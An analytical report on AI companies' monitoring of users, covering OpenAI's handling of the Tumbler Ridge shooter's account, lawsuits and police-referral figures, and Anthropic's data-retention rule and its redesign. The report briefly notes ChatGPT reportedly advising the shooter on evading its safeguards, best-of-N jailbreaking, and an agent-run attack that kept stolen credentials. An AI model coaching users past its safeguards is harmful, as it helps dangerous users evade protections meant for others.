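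Fear of a backlash could still have played a part, since a company can expect one without having experienced it. Apple's experience in 2021 had shown how customers might react to learning that a company inspects private material and reports some of it. The Wall Street Journal's later account of OpenAI's internal arguments gives a different reason. According to Inshorts' summary of that account, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, staff pushed for more referrals at a meeting, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. The summary does not make clear whether the lawyers were concerned about a legal duty, a principle or how a breach would look.

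The backlash might have made OpenAI more reluctant to refer users to the police between September 2025 and February 2026, but no public figures show how many people it referred in those months. Any such reluctance would have made no difference to Van Rootselaar's second account, because OpenAI says nobody there knew it was hers. The company's failure in that period was not recognising that a banned user had returned.

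Fixing that failure reduces users' privacy. A company can recognise returning users more reliably if it records their devices, demands phone numbers or checks identity documents, but it then has to collect more data about all its users to keep out the few it has banned.

### Looser criteria and an apology

OpenAI published a fuller account of its procedure on 28 April 2026. Comparing its wording with the company's earlier statements shows what changed.

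In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of "serious physical harm". In April 2026 it wrote that "we notify law enforcement" in cases of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The later wording dropped "serious physical" and replaced "may refer" with "notify". A few words in a company's blog post are weak evidence, but both changes suggest that OpenAI had become more willing to report users.

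The more important addition was the flexibility over target, weapon and time. Without it, a reviewer could justify not acting in almost any case because one of these details was missing.

OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in its new criteria. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after OpenAI banned her first account, and an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. The new criteria would cover a similar case only if reviewers treated strong signs of planning as imminent danger even without a date. OpenAI may intend this, but outsiders cannot tell from the published wording how reviewers apply the criteria.

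That spring, a local newspaper published a letter to the community in which Altman said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account". By then the company had stopped defending the outcome of its June decision, though it still maintains in court that it had no legal obligation to alert the police.

### Who decided not to call the police?

Seven families of people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. On 2 September another thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed suits in federal court in San Francisco.

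David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026).

The September complaints contained a new allegation that is directly relevant to whether concern for reputation weakens oversight. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), published by NPR, reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's investigators concluded in June 2025 that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs say the global affairs team overruled the investigators. That team handles public relations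 and policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it.

OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that it was "completely untrue" that political or public-relations factors played a part.

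No court has tested the allegation. The complaint makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client believes something without having direct knowledge of it. The plaintiffs may have a source inside the company, or they may be inferring the decision from an organisation chart. Kwon would know the answer, but he is defending his employer in a lawsuit. The Journal's report that the legal team argued for privacy fits Kwon's version somewhat better, because he says that team reports to him, but it does not rule out that others were involved.

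If the plaintiffs could prove this, it would be very strong evidence that an AI developer let its public image override its own safety staff. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Lehane is concerned about the political and public-relations fallout if such things become public. That motive is believable given how people reacted when they learned from the August post that OpenAI reads chats and calls the police, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

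### Does a chatbot company have a duty to warn?

On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suits. The company denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report.

American law generally does not require people to warn a stranger that someone else may be dangerous. The exception for therapists comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable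 care to protect the intended victim. The state later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a victim whom the therapist could reasonably identify.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that its position differs from a therapist's. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge risk and can ask another question, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has a transcript from a stranger who may be writing fiction. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI employs people to assess such threats and that, by their account, those people found this one credible. The lack of a named victim helps OpenAI under the California rule, although the children at a school would be easy to identify if the chats pointed to one.

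OpenAI's lawyers say that the company does not have a therapist's duty to warn, which is also in tension with chief executive Sam Altman's earlier argument that users should have the privacy they would have with a therapist. One can hold both views, because privilege and the duty to warn are separate rules, but the law gives therapists privilege partly on the understanding that they accept the duty.

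A court that imposed the duty would also have to consider how companies would respond. If the duty begins when staff read something alarming, the safest legal course might be to monitor less. A rival with no reviewers would have learned nothing about Van Rootselaar and would have had nothing to report. American law on CSAM has the same weakness, since it requires companies to report only what they know about. Companies that kept monitoring would instead have an incentive to refer anyone they had doubts about, because they would risk a lawsuit for staying silent but seldom for reporting too much.

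A statute could avoid the first problem by requiring companies to look, as some states now do for suicidal statements to companion chatbots. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run the non-profit Maiden Labs, sees Tumbler Ridge as a sign of what can go wrong when companies regulate themselves and no law makes them report violent threats. The American prosecutors who wrote to AI companies on 3 December asked them to do much the same without a statute.

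The suits also concern what ChatGPT said to her, and that part of the case does not depend on any duty to call the police. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its own safeguards. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By its count, ChatGPT turned down more than 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company adds that she disliked the updates of autumn 2025, wrote that she would switch to another AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent.

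OpenAI can use those numbers to answer the claim that its product encouraged her. They are less helpful in defending its monitoring, because each of the 1,800 refusals means the system detected something it should not assist with. If many of the refusals came from the second account, ChatGPT kept refusing a user whom no investigator was looking at.

OpenAI has taken the same position on a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over the case.

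### The fight over the chat logs

The litigation has also put OpenAI in the position of withholding chats. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A year earlier, people had been angry that OpenAI might show private chats to the authorities.

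OpenAI then asked the court to keep the logs sealed, citing the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her calling the reference to privacy law "vague" and noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She allowed narrow redactions, including some for practical advice on weapons, and ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December. The parties have yet to discuss how much of the complete logs to seal.

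Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If later courts decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, users will lose one of the few federal limits on what an AI company can voluntarily give the police.

The public complaints may show what information the reviewers had in June 2025, which would make the decision easier to judge, but they are less likely to show who made it. OpenAI has also asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, arguing that they concern the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. So even a ruling against OpenAI on that motion would not establish that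 Lehane's team overruled anyone. Establishing that would require internal documents and sworn testimony.

### From 15 to 30 a year to 200 in a quarter

OpenAI published its first count of police referrals on 30 October 2026. It had made "over 200" between July and September and wrote that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. In the same post, it announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and teenagers less practical information about weapons. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would also be able to end conversations in which someone seemed fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause an account after several such conversations. The company promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027.

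The older figure of 15 to 30 referrals in a typical year comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation by Georgia Wells, listed in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*. Employees told the Journal they had raised alarms at the time about users who described plans for real violence but whom OpenAI had not reported.

At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would make at least 800 referrals a year, which appears to be about 27 to 53 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30.

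The range is less exact than it looks. The Journal's number came from people inside the company and OpenAI's from a blog post, and the two may not count the same thing. One could cover only threats of violence while the other includes stalking or threats of self-harm. If OpenAI tells two police forces about one user, it might count one referral or two. The third quarter may also have been unusual. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests or charges.

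ChatGPT's user growth cannot account for most of the rise in referrals, although having more users would increase referrals under any criteria. If the number of users had doubled, referrals per user would still have gone up 13 to 27 times.

Government requests to OpenAI offer a rough comparison with its reports to the police. OpenAI published figures on these requests for the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page has those for the first half of 2026.

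| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For information other than the content of chats | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of chats | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In total, these went up about two and a half times in half a year. Police interest in ChatGPT was clearly growing quickly, but referrals seem to have grown far more. The starting point for that comparison is unclear. The most likely reason is a change in OpenAI's own practice. The company may have lowered its threshold for referrals, improved its detection or hired more investigators, and it probably did some of each after Tumbler Ridge.

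Police referrals over violence are still rare compared with reports about child abuse. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or roughly 63,000 a quarter, which is about 300 times the number of police referrals in the third quarter. Federal law requires OpenAI to report apparent child abuse images, which are illegal in themselves. But when a conversation is violent, it is usually evidence only of what someone might do later, and OpenAI has to decide for itself whether that evidence justifies a referral.

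### When a report may be wrong

With more referrals, OpenAI should miss fewer people like Van Rootselaar, but the police will also investigate more people who would never have hurt anyone. If a quarter of referrals concerned such people, 15 to 30 referrals a year would include about four to eight of them, and 800 would include 200. Their share would probably rise as the threshold for reporting fell, because OpenAI was already reporting the clearest cases.

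OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting plots with links to two news reports. One was about cyberstalking in Florida. The other, which Rijo summarises, was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. This partly answers the question of which police force OpenAI would contact, though only for one user abroad.

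Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life, and 54 days in custody is a small harm by comparison. If it is false, a man lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son because of things he wrote to a chatbot. No one outside the case can yet say which is true, so it is odd for OpenAI to offer the case as evidence that its referrals are working. By the dates given, he must also have been in custody by about 20 June, before the start of the quarter OpenAI was counting.

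The lawyer's objection deserves more attention than OpenAI gave it in its post. A chatbot's replies can show that the user was writing a story, that the chatbot introduced the violent idea, or that the user dropped it when challenged. They can also show that the user kept going after repeated refusals. In California, OpenAI complains that its opponents quote the shooter's chats selectively. If the lawyer is right about what the investigators received, a defendant in Brazil has a stronger version of the same complaint and far more at stake.

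OpenAI probably faces more pressure to report users to the police than to hold back, whatever the right balance is, because people harmed by too little reporting can complain more easily. Families harmed when the company did not make a referral can learn about it afterwards, find others in the same position and sue together, and courts have dozens of claims that it reported too little. Innocent people whom it reports are scattered and often don't know, and may never find out, why the police came.

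Besides the lawsuits, OpenAI faces an inquiry by British Columbia's privacy commissioner, one of the few bodies whose job is to protect users' privacy. The province's Personal Information Protection Act lets a company disclose personal information without consent only in certain circumstances, such as a compelling risk to someone's health or safety. A company could therefore report a planned shooting, but not every conversation that makes a reviewer uneasy.

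## What happened when Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data?

Banks, law firms and software makers that pay for AI models have much more power over AI companies than the people OpenAI wrongly reports to the police, because they can stop buying. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told business customers that it would keep for 30 days everything they sent to its most capable models, even if it had agreed to store nothing. Many of them declined to use those models, and within three months Anthropic had announced a redesign.

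Lost sales explain the change better than bad publicity does. Under the redesign, software still searches for patterns of misuse, but the logs stay with the customer, whose own staff review the alerts. Before the new system was ready, Anthropic let some customers go back to zero data retention, temporarily giving up part of its monitoring.

### The rule of 9 June

Anthropic introduced the rule along with two models. It offered Claude Mythos 5 only to approved partners and made Claude Fable 5 generally available. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with extra safeguards, especially against misuse in hacking and biology. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs from these models, and from later models of similar capability, for 30 days on every platform that offered them.

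The requirement changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans. It affected organisations with zero data retention, which now had to turn retention on to use the new models but could keep their old terms for older ones. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google Cloud faced the same requirement, but their logs stayed with the cloud provider.

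Anthropic's staff could read a retained conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a log they could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Babu reported for Reuters the next day that Anthropic could keep material for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it as breaking the company's usage policy.

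Anthropic later rewrote this passage. In the version in force by October, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company promised that by default none of its staff could read retained conversations. That sounds stricter, but flagged content was now only an example of when staff could read them, and "potential serious harm" had become "potential harm". The exception to the 30-day deletion had also widened from material in a safety investigation to anything the software had flagged. This is weak evidence of looser practice, because companies do reword their help pages without changing what they do, but a customer relying on the June wording would have reason to ask whether the practice had changed.

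### Patterns that no single request reveals

Anthropic wanted the data because software can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. Its help page mentions government espionage, extortion campaigns and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards.

OpenAI makes the same argument. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

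An invented example shows why it helps to see the questions together. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as other users to ask each of those three questions. A program that sees only one of the questions can raise its estimate of the chance that the account belongs to an attacker from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. That would not justify any action, because nearly everyone who asks is a student or a system administrator. A program that sees one account ask all three can multiply the odds by ten three times, which raises the estimate to about one in eleven.

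The multiplication assumes that the three questions are independent, but among innocent users they are not. A security tester the company has hired, for example, would ask all three. The true figure would therefore be lower than one in eleven, and somebody would still have to look at the context before closing an account. But a provider that deletes each conversation after answering it can never reach a figure higher than one in 1,000.

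Even under zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could already notice an account that set off its filters hundreds of times. That probably catches a good deal of best-of-N jailbreaking. It helps much less in a case like Houze's, where each question might look harmless and nobody knows which details matter until later questions arrive.

Stolen passwords and access keys are a better reason to retain data, because the customer is the victim. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, and that only a change in behaviour over time reveals the theft. According to the article, Anthropic wrote that it needed to store data for "a meaningful period of time" but did not explain why that should be 30 days.

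There is evidence that attacks of this kind happen. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic has not shown how much the new rule improved detection. Its September announcement gives no figure for attacks caught using the logs of customers who previously had zero retention.

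Anthropic gave another reason that got less attention. In its June launch announcement, the company said the data would also help it "identify and reduce false positives", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. That would benefit innocent users. Fable 5's filters were strict at launch, and people who only wanted help with medical data complained that the model refused them.

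### Customers who could not agree and customers who would not

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the rule. It said the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

Some customers had legal or contractual obstacles. Anthropic described what it had learned from them in its September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. When a business lets another company store its clients' data, it has to notify those clients and update its contracts. Many businesses also have to follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal files, financial information that is not yet public, or drug safety reports. Their own reviewers have the training and clearance to see it, and Anthropic's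 do not. A bank in that position would have had to refuse even if it agreed with Anthropic's safety argument.

European privacy law may have been another obstacle. It distinguishes a processor, which handles personal data on a customer's instructions, from a controller, which decides what the data are used for. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News argued that a company keeping prompts for its own safety purposes looks like a controller. People whose details appeared in the prompts could then ask Anthropic what it held about them, and a customer whose contract treated Anthropic as a processor might be in breach. No regulator's ruling supports this reading, but a cautious company lawyer would want the question settled before approving the model.

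Other objections came from distrust. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a Hacker News thread by the user lebovic, received 269 points and many angry comments. A programmer who uses Claude to write code may send it most of a company's codebase, so several commenters saw 30 days of logs as a copy of their product held by a possible competitor. Others focused on the words "almost all cases" in Anthropic's promise to delete the data. One wrote that "Surveillance is always advanced as a safety measure", and others cited 25 years of leaks about American intelligence programmes.

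A few people in the thread defended the rule, pointing out that it covered only the newest models and that Anthropic had promised not to train on the data and could hardly break that promise without losing its business customers. One asked how keeping prompts differed from using Gmail or Dropbox for confidential work. People who are content with a policy seldom join a thread about it, so the thread is little evidence of what developers in general think. The suspicious commenters were right that 30 days is a minimum, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the page setting out the terms in November.

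Babu reported, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule, and that the lawyers were concerned about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* called this "not-so-surprising". Those concerns could be about contracts, trust or both, because Microsoft builds its own AI models and would have been giving a rival confidential information. Microsoft also offers Fable 5 to its own cloud customers.

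*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in The Batch, the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. The foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, did so because its private questions would lose their value if they leaked, not because of any legal problem. The Batch itself objected that Anthropic could decide for itself what counted as unsafe, and so whose prompts its staff might read, whereas ordinary cloud companies look at customers' data only when a warrant or other legal process requires it.

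Anthropic's requirement also had supporters. The copy of its June page in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, which processes payments. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for "setting a strong standard". In September, however, Stripe also endorsed the replacement, saying it would let the company use the new models with the logs in its own cloud account, an arrangement it apparently preferred to having Anthropic keep its data.

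### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August, while Anthropic's rule was still in force. To see how it works, suppose someone steals a bank employee's access key for an AI model and spends a week using it to prepare an attack on another company.

Under OpenAI's existing zero-retention terms, software would check each of the thief's requests separately and then discard it. With Private Safety Processing, the requests and the model's answers go into storage the bank controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a version that stores them on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the bank holds. In both versions, OpenAI's software checks related interactions together, so it can detect a pattern across the week's requests.

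When the software finds a pattern, it sends the bank a full alert but tells OpenAI only the category and severity of the activity. OpenAI's staff cannot open the conversations, even flagged ones, but they can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The bank investigates with its own records and would presumably discover that its employee was asleep at the time. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose which text to show OpenAI.

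Images that may be CSAM are an exception. OpenAI keeps them for a person to review even under zero retention, as it did before.

The August post gives no price. Customers who want zero retention with the new system have to set up the storage themselves, so they presumably pay for it.

OpenAI's promise had limits. As of late November, its developer documentation allowed it to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models, with written notice. It could then keep their prompts in encrypted logs that no person would read unless the law required it. If OpenAI considered it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it could also have staff read what its classifiers flagged, which is close to what Anthropic had demanded in June. Both companies allowed for keeping such data, and they differed mainly over whether to do so for every customer or only for some.

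### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own redesign on 1 September, together with a new model, Claude Fable 5.1. The bank again keeps its prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It also checks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into a database they weren't asked to open.

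If the software finds something, it writes what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects it, looks up the conversations in the bank's own storage and decides what to do. According to Pogorelec, nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the text, and neither company trains models or classifiers on it. For customers on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the checks and the data never leave its systems.

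Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. The customer also pays the people who answer the alerts, and Help Net Security told security managers that they now have to staff this work themselves.

The two systems seem to differ in what the AI company learns. OpenAI receives a category and a severity. Anthropic says its flags go "directly to the customer", and its announcement mentions no equivalent signal for its own staff. If that description is complete, Anthropic relies on the bank to act on any pattern that appears only in the stored logs. A bank has a strong incentive to cancel a stolen key, but less reason to act quickly when the suspicious activity is profitable or embarrassing, or when one of its executives is responsible.

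Help Net Security observed that customers had objected only to who did the reviewing, not to the review itself. In Nissenbaum's terms, Anthropic had changed who received the information, and the redesign reversed that change. Banks already monitor their staff for fraud and leaks, so a bank employee reading another employee's flagged prompts breaks no established norm in that industry. The employees may see it differently. Anthropic negotiated with their employers, and a worker who has told Claude about a health problem might well prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation rather than a colleague.

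### What customers could use by late November

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in the week of 23 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*; Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Eligible organisations could use it if they bought Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, but Microsoft's customers still had to wait. By then, OpenAI listed zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for approved customers.

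Anthropic had not abolished the June rule. Its *Covered Models* page still listed retention for at least 30 days as the default for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Some September headlines had suggested that the rule was gone, including Willing's (2026) *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The Stack, a technology news site, more accurately reported that customers still had to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

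Neither redesign covered personal accounts. Anthropic kept its older terms for them, under which it stores conversations and can review them for safety. OpenAI's system is also for businesses, and its free and paying ChatGPT users kept their existing settings. A patient asking Claude about a diagnosis on a personal account therefore has weaker privacy protection than a bank asking it to summarise a contract.

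### Zero retention while customers waited

On 1 September Anthropic also announced that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. The new system's beta came twelve weeks later. Anthropic was still offering the temporary arrangement then, and had extended it to Fable 5.2. The table shows how Anthropic's monitoring differed under each arrangement.

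| Arrangement | Software checks each request | Software compares requests over time | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention before June | Yes | At most through stored classifier results | Normally nobody, since no text is stored |
| June rule | Yes | Yes | Approved reviewers at Anthropic |
| Temporary zero retention from September | Yes | At most through stored classifier results | Normally nobody, since no text is stored |
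| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Yes | Yes | The customer's staff |

For customers on the temporary arrangement, monitoring went back to what it had been before June. In August Anthropic had called retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests, but a few weeks later it offered to do without retention. This is the clearest case in the episode of a developer weakening its oversight under pressure.

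The risk was probably modest. Anthropic chose who was eligible and generally limited the arrangement to a customer's own internal applications. It still checked each request as it arrived and could withdraw the arrangement if it found misuse. Large companies with known identities are unlikely to plan cyberattacks, but their keys are worth stealing, and Anthropic had given theft of enterprise credentials as one of its main reasons for keeping the data. Nobody outside the company knows whether any misuse went unnoticed in those months.

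If the permanent redesign works as Anthropic describes, it keeps more of the monitoring, because software can still compare requests over days and across accounts. Human review may even improve, because the bank's security team can phone the employee to ask about a request, while a reviewer at Anthropic has only the transcript.

The new system has drawbacks for Anthropic. Its reviewers could have compared a flagged case at one bank with similar cases elsewhere, but a bank's staff see only their own. In June, Anthropic had ruled out training new Claude models on the data but could still use it for safety purposes. The new system also rules out training classifiers on it, so Anthropic can no longer use these logs to reduce the false alarms that users complained about.

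### What outsiders can check

A customer can confirm some of this by seeing that the logs are in its own storage, controlling the keys, and checking the access records to see when Anthropic's software opened the logs. But The Batch pointed out that "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different promises. Software has to decrypt and read text to look for patterns in it, wherever the text is stored. Customers still have to trust the companies about what that software does and what it passes on.

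When The Batch made this criticism in late August, neither company had published the criteria its software uses to identify attacks or an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. A company's description of its own system is useful to security engineers, but it can't replace an independent test.

The public can check even less, because neither announcement includes figures on how many alerts the software raises, how many of those are real, or how many attacks it misses. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether comparing requests over time catches enough misuse to justify the intrusion.

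Moving the logs also changes who might have to produce them in court. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never had their data. Under the new systems, logs do exist, on the customer's servers. Someone suing the customer could very likely obtain them. The Batch noted that neither company had addressed whether someone suing an AI developer could obtain them too.

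### Lost sales, a rival or embarrassment?

Anthropic appears to have been planning its changes before OpenAI's preview, although the preview came one day before the press reported Anthropic's plans and made it look as though OpenAI had forced Anthropic to act. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called the preview "an immediate competitive wedge". Sophia of Reuters reported on 20 August that Anthropic had been working on the changes for months, with more than 100 customers involved. Her anonymous source may have wanted to protect Anthropic's image. But Anthropic couldn't have consulted that many customers overnight, and the Wells Fargo security chief and the head of a banking-security group both described taking part in the design.

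Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached "both the same conclusion - and the same solution", according to The Stack. This is plausible because they were listening to much the same customers. Competition may still have affected the timing, though neither company has confirmed this. Anthropic offered temporary zero retention less than two weeks after OpenAI had promised to keep offering it, and a bank that could get zero retention from OpenAI immediately would have had little reason to wait for Anthropic until the autumn.

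The pressure from customers is much better documented. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kate Jensen, its head of Americas, said the company had spent hundreds of hours with customers on the alternative. It consulted every American bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that answering customers' concerns might become a normal part of releasing a model, alongside making it more intelligent.

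Reputation probably mattered less. Anthropic took the suspicion seriously enough to insist in September that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would. But the relief it offered went to organisations that could not easily buy under the old terms. Individual developers were complaining in public about surveillance, and those on personal plans got no concession. If embarrassment had been the main pressure, Anthropic would probably have offered them something.

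Anthropic could also give banks and law firms what they asked for without abandoning its purpose. They accepted that software would examine their prompts, but objected to where the text was stored and who would read it. Neither new system would help someone who objects to the examination itself.

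## Does the word surveillance change what people think and do?

When Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts for 30 days, banks raised problems with contracts and client data, while commenters on Hacker News talked about surveillance. If that word makes people oppose monitoring they would otherwise accept, or stop using a service, companies have reason to fear the word regardless of how their systems work.

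The way monitoring is described changes people's opinion of it, sometimes by ten percentage points or more, but largely because the description tells them who is watched, why, and who controls the monitoring. None of the main experiments changed only the word "surveillance". There is some evidence that people avoided sensitive reading and searches after learning about government surveillance in 2013. Chatbot users say they worry about privacy, but there is little sign that many have stopped using chatbots.

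### How journalists frame monitoring

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account of framing in a 1993 article. He argued that when journalists make some parts of an event easier to notice, they favour a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, how bad it is and what somebody should do about it. A frame can mislead even if every sentence is true, because readers seldom notice when facts they don't know are left out.

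Most research on how surveillance is framed is about surveillance by governments. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's mass collection of phone and internet data. Karin Wahl-Jorgensen, Lucy Bennett and Gregory Taylor (2017) analysed how British newspapers and blogs covered the affair. They found newspapers tended to normalise surveillance by stressing national security and by covering spying on politicians more than mass surveillance of citizens. Blogs gave more space to people's rights.

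Albert Wong and Valerie Belair-Gagnon did a simpler word count for the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2013. In four large American newspapers, words usually used to support surveillance, such as "terrorism" and "security", outnumbered words such as "privacy" and "liberty". The margin ranged from 11 per cent at the Washington Post to 36 per cent at USA Today. The method is crude, since it counts "terrorism" as supportive even when a columnist mocks it as an excuse. But both studies are evidence against the idea that journalists automatically treat monitoring as spying.

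The press may treat technology companies more harshly. In August 2025, when OpenAI disclosed that it might report some users to the police, Futurism put the label "CopGPT" above a headline about people being "furious". In the article, Al-Sibai wrote that OpenAI had "quietly announced" the practice, that the passage was "buried" in a long post, and that the company had "admitted" to scanning conversations. The German site heise online covered the same post, but its headline was about OpenAI reading along "in case of doubt" and didn't mention the police or the anger.

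Just over a month later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* summarised the August disclosure while covering OpenAI's latest report on malicious users. The two American sites presented the company's monitoring differently when compared using Entman's four elements.

| | Futurism | Gizmodo |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | OpenAI scans private conversations and may call the police | Criminals and propagandists misuse ChatGPT, while users want privacy |
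| Cause | A company that seems unable to control its product | Scammers, hackers and governments |
| Judgement | Mostly outrage, including a joke about Stalin | A "tightrope" between two reasonable aims |
| Remedy | Critics want OpenAI to fix the product or take it off the market | OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour, not single messages |

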